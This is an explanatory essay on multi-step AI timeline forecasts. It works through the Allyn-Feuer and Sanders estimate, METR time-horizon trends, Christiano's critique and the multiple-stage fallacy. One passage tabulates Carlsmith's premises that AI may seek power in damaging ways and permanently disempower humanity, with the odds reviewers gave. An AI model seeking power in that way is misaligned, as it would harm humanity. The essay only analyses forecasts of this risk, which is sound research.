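# How reliable are AI timeline forecasts built from many uncertain steps?

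## What is an AI timeline forecast built from steps?

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated milestone, such as doing nearly all paid work. Forecasters usually publish only a few points on that distribution, for example a 10% chance by 2027, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2045. The 50% date is the median, which means the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to be reached by then.

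A forecast built from steps starts with a list of things that must happen before the milestone can, such as the invention of an algorithm, a fall in the price of computing or the building of chip factories. The forecaster estimates each step separately, then combines the estimates into a probability or a date. Other AI timeline forecasts come from surveys of researchers or from prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome.

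Many statements about timing are not forecasts in this sense. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), carefully defines its milestone as AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. On timing, it says only that it is "plausible" that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. That is enough for the paper's purpose, which is to have safety measures ready early. But "plausible" could mean 5% or 60%, so nobody will be able to judge the statement right or wrong.

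### Fixing the milestone

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster defines the event. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, by 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that full automation requires employers to put the machines to work, which takes time. Productivity gains from electricity, for example, trailed its adoption in American factories by two to four decades. But 69 years is a long time for deployment, and the review lists the gap as one of the survey's framing effects, in which respondents give different answers when the wording changes.

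Three milestones matter most for forecasts built from steps. The most demanding is transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) defines as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. A machine that could do any job for $1,000 an hour would not count. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this definition to require deployment at scale, so their steps include cheap robots, a huge expansion of chip and power production, and running costs below $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work.

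The Automated Coder is a much narrower milestone and doesn't involve robots. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose earlier AI 2027 model forecast the arrival of a slightly stronger milestone, the superhuman coder.

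The Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, comes between the two. At this stage, the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is harder than coding because research includes deciding which experiments are worth running.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. On the same day, from the same evidence, they gave only a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Three years earlier, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had estimated a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Some of the difference reflects real disagreement and the fast progress in between, but a good part comes from the forecasts using different milestones. For example, if AI took over all the research at one company in 2027,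 and robots were still too scarce in 2043 to do most manual work, neither forecast would have been wrong.

Forecasters also differ in how they treat outside events that could slow AI progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders lower their estimate because regulation, war, pandemics or economic depression could derail progress. Lifland and colleagues assume there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if governments ordered a pause in 2027, the November forecast would go untested.

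Ideally, a milestone is exact enough that people could agree whether it has happened. The Automated Coder and SAR are not quite that exact, because both are defined by what a company would prefer in a choice it may never face. Prediction markets need stricter definitions so that bets can be settled. Sarma and colleagues think this biases market dates early, because a target concrete enough to settle a bet tends to be narrower, and so easier to hit, than what most people mean by AGI.

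### Conditional probability and calibration

Suppose a traveller has to change trains. The first train is punctual on 80% of days. On those days the traveller catches the connection 90% of the time, and on the other days only 20% of the time. The 90% is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. If A is "the first train is punctual" and B is "the traveller catches the connection", the notation is P(B|A), and the chance of both is

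P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Over all days, the traveller catches the connection 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). Multiplying 0.8 by this overall figure gives 0.61, which is too low because the overall figure includes days when the first train was late, and A rules those days out. In a longer chain, too, each new probability is the chance of a step given that every earlier step has happened.

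Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often things happen. Suppose the traveller writes down the probability of making the connection each morning. The traveller is well calibrated if the connection works out on about 70% of the mornings marked 70%. Judging this takes many mornings, because one missed train on a morning marked 90% proves very little.

Forecasters of advanced AI have no series of past outcomes to check their forecasts against, because the milestone will arrive once, if at all. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters can build a record on shorter-term questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but accuracy on those does not guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event.

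### Three ways of combining steps

One way is to fix a date and multiply. For each step, the forecaster estimates the probability that it happens by that date, given that the earlier steps do. With made-up numbers for 2043:

A forecast might give a 50% chance of cheap enough hardware by 2043, a 60% chance of good enough software given that hardware, and an 80% chance of wide deployment given both. Multiplying these probabilities (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24) gives a 24% chance that all three happen by 2043.

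Allyn-Feuer and Sanders build their forecast this way, from ten events. The events can be listed in logical rather than chronological order, as long as each probability assumes that the events above it happen. The result is a single point on the distribution, the probability by 2043. To get the probability by 2053, the forecaster has to estimate every step again, since nearly all of them become more likely with ten more years.

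Another way is to estimate how long each step takes and add up the durations:

An AI timeline forecast built from steps might add together two years to automate coding, one more to automate AI research, and three more to build the factories and robots. The total is six years, so a forecast made in late 2026 points to late 2032.

This assumes that each step starts only after the previous one finishes. If construction can begin while the research is still going on, the total is too long. Adding the median durations of the steps also doesn't generally give the median total. Suppose two steps each have a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting five. The median for each is one year, yet the chance of finishing both within two years is only 36%, and the median total is six years. Modellers therefore usually have a computer draw a duration for every step, add up the durations,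 and repeat this thousands of times.

The remaining method is to extend a trend. The forecaster picks something measurable that has been growing steadily, decides what level corresponds to the milestone, and works out when the trend gets there. For a quantity with a constant doubling time,

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level).

Kokotajlo's median estimates in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* make a convenient example. They concern coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and the quantity assumed to double is uplift minus one, so that no speed-up counts as zero:

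In this forecast, uplift is 2x in August 2026 and must reach 20x for an Automated Coder. The uplift above 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, until May 2028. A forecaster who allows 6 more months for work the measure misses would say November 2028.

The 21 months follow from the inputs, but the 6 months are pure judgement (and invented here). The threshold is often not much firmer.

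Forecasters can also mix the methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive largely from trends, then simulate how long it will take to get from there to AI that outperforms top experts. Halstead manually sets a six-month minimum for this period in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for bottlenecks that the model leaves out.

### The time horizon measure

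Forecasters have relied most on the trend in AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025 at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

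METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises. In symbols, for a task that takes a human time t,

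P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, not, as people often assume, how long the AI can work alone. The AI is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies across two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is more like a new contractor than an employee who already knows the project.

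For a timeline forecast, the growth rate matters more than the exact level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about 1.2 doublings, or eight months on a seven-month trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's early-2026 revision, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend. A thousandfold increase, about ten doublings, would take under three years at the new rate instead of nearly six.

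Each doubling of the time horizon may not be the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. The paper found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

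The measure is also close to its upper limit. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set it adopted in January 2026. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continued for some capabilities, but performance on work that requires judgement lagged behind coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

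The extra months in a trend forecast have to cover this sort of gap, and there is no agreement on how many are needed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that the benchmark trend badly overstates what AI can do on messy real work, and that the overstatement is growing. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead have a more basic problem with the trend, because they do not know what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. In August 2026 they gave the most weight to coding uplift instead.

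### Why break the question up at all?

There is no base rate for the arrival of AGI, but there are decades of data on the price of computing and some history of how often wars and depressions happen. Splitting the question into steps lets a forecaster use that evidence and guess only at the steps that lack it.

Breaking a forecast into steps also makes disagreements easier to locate. If one person says "2030" and another says "2060", they can compare their estimates for each step and find where they differ. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer their list partly so that readers who reject their numbers can do this. Sarma and colleagues see the same benefit in Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how AI might speed up AI research, because writing out the assumptions showed that whether the transition is gradual or sudden depends largely on how fast AI takes over research work.

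Building a forecast from steps can change the forecaster's own mind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ended up with a much lower estimate than their intuition had suggested. Working through the steps may have corrected a bad intuition, or it may have misled them. Any forecast of this type could mislead a forecaster in two main ways.

The estimates for the listed steps may be wrong. A forecaster may use an overall probability where a conditional one is needed, as in the train example, or choose a threshold that turns out to have little to do with the milestone.

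The list of steps may also be incomplete. One forgotten step with an 80% chance would cut the 24% in the multiplication example to 19%, while a forgotten alternative route to the milestone would raise it. Even professional forecasters can miss a step. Until the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's model left out the time AI companies need to retrain their systems before they benefit from new algorithms. Adding it somewhat slowed the simulated progress after full coding automation, and the forecasters warn that they may have missed similar things.

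## What happens when ten uncertain steps are multiplied together?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their forecast for a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The contest set both the milestone and the year 2043. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They expected "stunning" progress in AI over the next 20 years but put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%.

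Each estimate in their list assumes success on the lines above it, and the last column multiplies the estimates together so far.

| What must happen by 2043 | Estimate | Running product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| Researchers invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
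| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

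The engineering and construction steps account for most of the reduction, bringing the total down to 1.1%. The chance of avoiding all five derailments in the wider world is about 38%, which lowers the total to 0.4%.

### What the estimates refer to

The 60% for algorithms is the chance that AI will be able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing. Sanders also thought higher figures were reasonable, but pointed out that much easier problems were taking longer than expected and that AI scientists had often been overconfident.

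Learning speed is a separate step in the forecast because people take years to become good at their jobs, and there may not be that much time to train AI. If the right algorithms arrive in 2038, only about five years are left to train AI for almost every occupation by the forecast's 2043 deadline. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess, could practise very quickly because a computer can simulate the board and work out who won. A self-driving car has to learn partly on real roads, with people checking its mistakes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40% chance that researchers find a way for AI to learn faster than people do.

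The robot and chip estimates are about quantity as well as quality, because the milestone requires deployment at scale.

Each derailment figure is the chance that a type of event, such as war, does not delay transformative AGI past 2043. The 70% for war is therefore higher than the chance of no war, since a war might not cause such a delay. For depressions, the paper starts from a risk of about 0.5% a year, or 10% over 20 years. Its final figure of 95% implies that about half of those depressions would delay transformative AGI past 2043.

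### Where the 16% comes from

The lowest estimate in the table is for running costs, and it begins with the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), the basic arithmetic steps that computers use to run AI. They get there by asking how much arithmetic an artificial network needs to imitate a single neuron fairly precisely. This comes to around a million operations per second for each synapse, or connection between neurons. With about 10¹⁴ synapses in a brain, the total is

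10¹⁴ × 10⁶ = 10²⁰ FLOPS.

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, runs at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOPS. Matching the upper brain estimate would take a million of them. If each rents for an illustrative $2.50 an hour, a million cost $2.5 million an hour, which is 100,000 times too much. The paper likewise says that hardware and software together must become at least 100,000 times more efficient than they are now.

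Better hardware can close part of this gap. The rest has to come from AI that needs less computing than the brain estimate suggests, either because its algorithms are more efficient than the brain or because the estimate was too high. The paper considers a range of outcomes for both and adds up the combinations that get below $25. Here is a simplified version:

| Hardware improvement | Chance | Software improvement still needed | Chance | Both |
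| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 40% | 10,000 times | 5% | 2% |
| 100 times | 50% | 1,000 times | 20% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 100 times | 40% | 4% |

The last column adds up to 16%. Most of these odds are invented to show the method, but the paper does give roughly a 20% chance that AI will need a thousand times less computing than the brain estimate.

That makes the 16% very sensitive to the brain estimate, which is among the least certain numbers in the paper. Sanders later said that good arguments could persuade him to lower the brain estimate somewhat, and that lowering it by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%.

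### Changing the estimates

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and warn that they will struggle to get above 10%. Here are the results when the remaining estimates stay the same:

| Change | Chance by 2043 |
| --- | --- |
| Raise running costs from 16% to 36% | 0.9% |
| Make success on running costs certain | 2.5% |
| Make algorithms and fast learning certain | 1.7% |
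| Make all three certain | 10.4% |

Someone could therefore believe that the software and its running costs are completely solved and still get only a one in ten chance. Ten equal estimates would each have to be 80% to give about the same answer.

But the remaining estimates should change too. Sanders explained that the derailment risks are high partly because the paper places transformative AGI, if it comes by 2043 at all, near the end of the period, so even a short delay could push it past the deadline. If AI were otherwise on course for 2035, a four-year delay from a war would still leave it before 2043. Anyone who is much more optimistic about the technology should therefore also raise the estimated chances of avoiding derailment, and the figures in the table are too low for such a person.

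### The defence of the method

Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain requirements nearly always gives a small number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this and ask whether their framework is fair. They say it could fail by ignoring alternative routes to the milestone or by using overall probabilities where conditional ones are needed.

On alternative routes, they answer that the steps are generic. The list does not assume any particular algorithm or design. Its main technical assumption, which seems safe enough, is that AI in 2043 will run on semiconductor chips made in very expensive factories and powered by electricity.

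They also tried to use conditional probabilities. The 46% for chips and power, for example, is much higher than they would give without assuming success on the earlier steps, because they expect a world with nearly finished AGI to build factories and power stations far faster than the world of 2023 did. They likewise assume much cheaper chips. Some adjustments lower the probabilities, because they think a world close to transformative AGI would face more risk of war, regulation and engineered pandemics.

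The strict definition of transformative AGI also lowers the estimate, since even superhuman AI would not count if it cost more than human workers. Sanders said they would have given higher probabilities for a looser milestone, such as AI as smart as humans. They also forecast substantially higher chances of transformative AGI after 2043, so their low estimate is partly due to the deadline.

Sanders also argued that 0.4% is less confident than it looks. None of the ten estimates is below 16% or above 95%, and he saw the small product as a consequence of being uncertain about all of them. This is right but incomplete, because 0.4% still means odds of about 250 to 1 against. A forecaster can reach those odds from moderate estimates only if the milestone really needs every item on the list.

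### Strength in one area, weakness in another

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued against multiplying the steps together. His main objection is that many of them are quantities, and a large amount of one can make up for a shortage of another.

He compared the method to a mistake about normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. Take five independent quantities that each have a 50% chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is

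(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

The sum of the five quantities has a 50% chance of being above average, because one big surplus can cover several small shortfalls. If the milestone depends on the sum, a forecaster who multiplies the five chances will be badly wrong.

Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer did not believe anything like this, and that their framework avoids the problem by using conditional probabilities. Christiano correctly answered that conditional probabilities don't help. In the example, the second quantity still has a one-half chance of being above average given that the first is. Every conditional probability is accurate and the product is still 1/32, but the forecaster has calculated the chance of the wrong event.

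This criticism doesn't apply to the paper's running-cost estimate, where good software can compensate for disappointing hardware. Christiano missed this at first, and later added a note to his comment calling that part of his criticism unfair. Sanders cited the same calculation as evidence that the paper already did what Christiano was asking for.

It applies much better to chips and power. The number of chips the world needs depends on how much computing each AI worker uses, so Christiano could not see what "massively scale" meant as a separate step. He would rather estimate the amounts and then check how often they combine to reach the goal. A lower brain estimate ought to raise the 46% too. Sanders thought it would have little effect on the later steps, since those already assume that running costs have fallen below $25. That seems wrong, because costs of $24 and 24 cents both meet that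 condition, but if the difference comes from needing less computing, the cheaper AI needs about a hundredth as many chips. A lower brain estimate makes outcomes like the 24-cent one more common.

### Disputes over particular steps

Christiano also had trouble separating algorithms from computing power. He guessed that 2013 methods could do roughly anything 2023 AI could, given far more computing power and some adjustment. If so, the failure of small systems is weak evidence about whether the algorithms are good enough. Sanders thought it was clear that the algorithms and data for AGI did not exist yet. To test this, another commenter imagined a model trained using 10⁵⁰ operations, on hardware that could never physically exist, and gave 2023 methods about an 80% chance of producing AGI that way. Sanders put the chance of success on a first attempt at 0.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent.

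Christiano noted that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and new ones within tens of hours. AI can also practise in tens of thousands of copies at once. Sanders agreed with most of this, and said that learning speed would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed in 2023. He expected real-world feedback to be the bottleneck, citing self-driving cars. Christiano objected that the paper had already listed weak algorithms and insufficient computing as obstacles, and either would explain the slow progress of self-driving cars. Using that slow progress as evidence for a third obstacle seems to count the same evidence more than once.

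Christiano doubted the brain estimate most. It implied that replicating the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet AI already matched people on many measurable tests of perception. Sanders replied that they did not think AI had to simulate neurons precisely, and that they fully expected it to beat the brain at many tasks. This does not really explain why the computing needed to imitate a neuron is a good starting point for estimating the computing needed to do a job.

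I think Sanders had the stronger argument about robots, on the evidence they discussed. Christiano suggested that sufficiently powerful AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while weaker AI would need better ones. Sanders pointed out that plenty of intelligent people would happily operate robots remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly anyone employs them to do it. If human minds can't make existing robots useful for most jobs, human-level AI probably can't either. Christiano clarified that he had meant AI well above human level, but Sanders's point still applies to less capable AI.

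They also disagreed about whether war belongs in the list. Christiano saw it as something that lengthens the timeline, rather than a separate requirement, and thought the forecast should also include events that shorten it. Another commenter worked out what that could do. Suppose there is a 5% chance each of an international race, a scientific breakthrough by expensive AGI, and an investment boom, and that any one of them would be enough to put the milestone back on track. The chance of at least one is

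1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%,

which raises the overall forecast from 0.4% to about 14%. Even 1% each would give roughly 3%. Those events would have to be remarkably powerful, since the paper expects most futures to miss 2043 by a wide margin. Still, Sanders accepted that he and Allyn-Feuer had not given such events their own probability, and called it very reasonable to do so.

Sanders suggested that the biggest underlying disagreement was over how much AI would speed up its own development, and Christiano agreed. If AI takes over research and engineering early, it can help with several of the later steps at once.

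### The estimates in late 2026

The 60% estimate for algorithms now looks too low, given how far AI time horizons have grown since early 2025. The remaining doubt is about the breadth of AI's abilities, because METR's November results showed slower progress on work that requires judgement. Those results are weaker evidence about learning speed, because software tasks provide the quick, easily obtained feedback that Sanders expected many other jobs to lack.

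Running costs look better still, at least for work on a computer. An AI model does about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) for each token, or fragment of a word, that it writes. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but suppose one uses a trillion parameters and writes 100 tokens a second:

2 × 10¹² × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS.

This is half a million times less than the lower brain estimate. Even if the chips run at only a tenth of their full speed, the work needs the equivalent of two H100s, which cost $5 an hour at the earlier price. Long inputs, or many copies working together, could push the cost well above $25 an hour, and a low price counts towards the milestone only for jobs the AI can do. But the software tasks AI now completes make it hard to believe that human-level work generally needs 10²⁰ FLOPS.

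Even with this much lower figure, chips and power remain a serious constraint. A billion copies of that model would need two billion H100s. Each chip would draw about a kilowatt, including cooling, so together they would draw about two terawatts, more than half of the electricity the world generates. Chips ten times as efficient would reduce that share to around 6%. As Christiano said, the answer depends enormously on computing per worker, and a single estimate of 46% doesn't show this.

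METR's tasks all take place on computers, so AI's progress on them is no reason to raise the 60% for robots. By Sanders's argument, if companies start hiring large numbers of people to operate robots remotely, the robots' bodies are probably good enough and only the AI is missing.

More than three of the 20 years have passed without a derailment. If the risk were spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding all five derailments would have risen from 38% to about 44%. But the risk of derailment by regulation probably rises over time, since governments have more reason to step in as AI gets more powerful.

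A forecaster making a generous update could treat algorithms, learning speed and running costs as certain, put the chance of avoiding derailments at 44%, and leave robots at 60% and chips and power at 46%. Multiplying these gives 12%, thirty times the original forecast. To get a much higher figure, the forecaster would have to expect faster progress on robots, factories and power stations, or fewer derailments because the technology arrives years before the deadline.

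The milestone that the original forecast gave a 0.4% chance may still not be reached in the 17 years left. It requires AI to do nearly all valuable work, including nursing, plumbing and construction, for no more than people charge. AI that did every desk job cheaply by 2030 would discredit several of the estimates but still fall short of the milestone.

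## Is multiplying stages a fallacy?

The arithmetic behind a multiplied forecast is a theorem of probability called the chain rule. For steps A₁ to Aₙ,

P(all n steps) = P(A₁) × P(A₂|A₁) × … × P(Aₙ|all earlier steps).

Nobody disputes this formula, which is exact however strongly the steps depend on each other. But it gives the probability of the steps, and a forecaster wants the probability of the milestone:

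P(milestone) = P(all steps) × P(milestone|all steps) + P(milestone without all the steps).

The last term covers alternative routes, and a forecaster who only multiplies the steps leaves it out.

In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, described what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a very small number. He objected that this can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that go on to happen. He blamed three mistakes: updating too little on the success of earlier stages, forgetting alternative routes, and choosing middling probabilities for every stage.

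### Silver's forecast for Trump

His main example came from Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to get through six stages: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and (1/2)⁶ is about 1.6%.

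By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's original estimate of 50% for each of the other two would have given him a 25% chance of passing both, but prediction markets put him at 75%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate in August might have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised a lot of people. He thought the mistake was in the estimates for the late stages. A candidate who has already passed four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, but the 50% estimates seem to be based on how strong Trump looked in August.

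A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose Trump had the same chance of passing every stage, and Silver had no idea what it was, so that he considered every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. The chance of passing the first stage is then 1/2. Each success is evidence of strength, and after k successes in a row the chance of another is (k + 1)/(k + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The chance of passing all six is

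1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 = 1/7, or about 14%.

This is nine times Silver's estimate, although both start from 50%. After four wins, the model gives Trump a 71% chance of passing the last two stages. This is so close to the markets' 75% partly by luck, but Silver himself later reached a similar view. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, quotes him as writing that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate.

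Silver mainly regretted not having built a proper statistical model. Wang (2016) agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* and added that the data had long pointed towards Trump.

Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, gave another reason to doubt Silver's 1.6% estimate. All 17 candidates had to attract attention, survive scrutiny and collect delegates. If each had a 1.6% chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, yet somebody had to win. Silver could have answered that more conventional candidates had better than even odds at each stage. But Trump was leading in the polls, so Silver would have needed a good reason to rate so many of the others higher.

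One nomination can't show that the method is bad, because things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky chose this case after the forecast had started to go wrong. Trump's nomination is about nine times as likely under the 14% forecast as under Silver's, which is decent evidence against Silver's number but much weaker evidence against multiplying stages in general.

### One unknown behind many steps

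Trump's strength as a candidate affected all six stages. AI forecasts also have unknowns that affect several stages, such as how much AI can speed up research.

Suppose a milestone needs ten steps. A forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of a favourable world, in which each step has a 95% chance of success, and a 70% chance of an unfavourable one, in which each has a 40% chance. Within either world the steps are independent. The chance that all ten succeed is

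0.3 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Nearly all of this comes from the favourable world. But someone who considers the steps one at a time will give each its average chance, which is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 56.5%. Multiplying ten of those gives

0.565¹⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

The answer is more than fifty times too low, even though 56.5% is the correct overall probability of every step. To get the right answer from the chain rule, the forecaster has to revise the odds of being in the favourable world after each success:

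| Steps already completed | Chance that the world is favourable | Chance that the next step succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 57% |
| 1 | 50% | 68% |
| 2 | 71% | 79% |
| 3 | 85% | 87% |
| 5 | 97% | 93% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 95% |

The later figures look far too high to someone who still thinks the favourable world is unlikely. A forecaster who knows about conditional probabilities might raise the last nine estimates to 70% and think that generous. The result would be 2.3%, about an eighth of the right answer. Yudkowsky suspected that even people who know the rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds much less than seeing one.

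The 18% doesn't match the true chance in either world, which is 60% in one and about 0.01% in the other. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages are misleading when conditional probabilities are this uncertain, and prefers to show how likely each level of risk is. Showing this range is more informative, but a forecaster who has to give one probability for the milestone should still say 18%.

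### The case for correlation as the main culprit

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who multiply the probabilities of stages nearly always underestimate how closely the stages are connected. Its author thinks this is a bigger problem than overlooking other routes to the outcome, and suggests two reasons people make this mistake.

A forecaster's general beliefs affect several estimates at once. Someone who doubts that companies will take dangerous risks for profit will give low probabilities both to companies building risky AI and to their releasing it. If companies do build it, the forecaster should question that general belief and raise the second estimate, but it is much easier to accept the one surprise and leave the second estimate unchanged.

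The other reason is that forecasters often break a question down because somebody disagrees with them. If the early steps happen, the people who expected them deserve more trust about the later ones, even if the forecaster still can't follow their reasoning. The post compares this to a trader who bets against the market and loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should be more hesitant to bet against the market on Boeing, even with a new reason.

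The post also cites a theorem about logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Suppose a simple procedure produces a series of statements that are consistent with the reasoner's axioms. If the reasoner assumes that the first n are true, its probability for the next one approaches 100% as n grows. The theorem doesn't specify how quickly this happens, so it is not much help with a list of ten steps.

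The post's evidence from real forecasts comes from reviews of Carlsmith (2022). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* multiplied the probabilities of six premises and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Several reviewers gave their own probabilities for the same premises. The post converts these to log-odds, a scale that spreads out values near 0% and 100%, and checks whether reviewers who gave a high number for one premise also gave a high number for another. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. If the sign of each correlation were a fair coin toss, the chance of at least 13 positives would be 0.4%.

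The author told readers to put almost no trust in this result. The 15 correlations are not independent, because they reuse the same few people's answers. The author also left out one reviewer, assumed some of another's numbers, and wondered whether they would have included the test in the post if it had given the opposite result.

A more basic problem with the test is that it compares people. Some reviewers may be more worried than others about every premise, even if each has handled the conditional probabilities correctly. The correlation still matters to a reader who can't tell which reviewer is right, because the reviewers' outlooks then work like the favourable and unfavourable worlds in the example. Such a reader should average the reviewers' final answers rather than average their answers to each premise and multiply those averages.

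In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to estimate Carlsmith's premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build the relevant kind of AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
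| Some of it seeks power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This ends with humanity losing power permanently | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall probability given | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' combined answers on the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, but their combined overall probability was five times higher. A minority who were worried about every premise could produce this gap. The way Good Judgment combined the answers might also explain some of it because, for example, the product of medians can differ from the median of the products.

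### When dependence makes the product too high

Connections between steps can also shift a forecast in the other direction. Language models are useful for studying this because researchers can run the same chain of steps many times.

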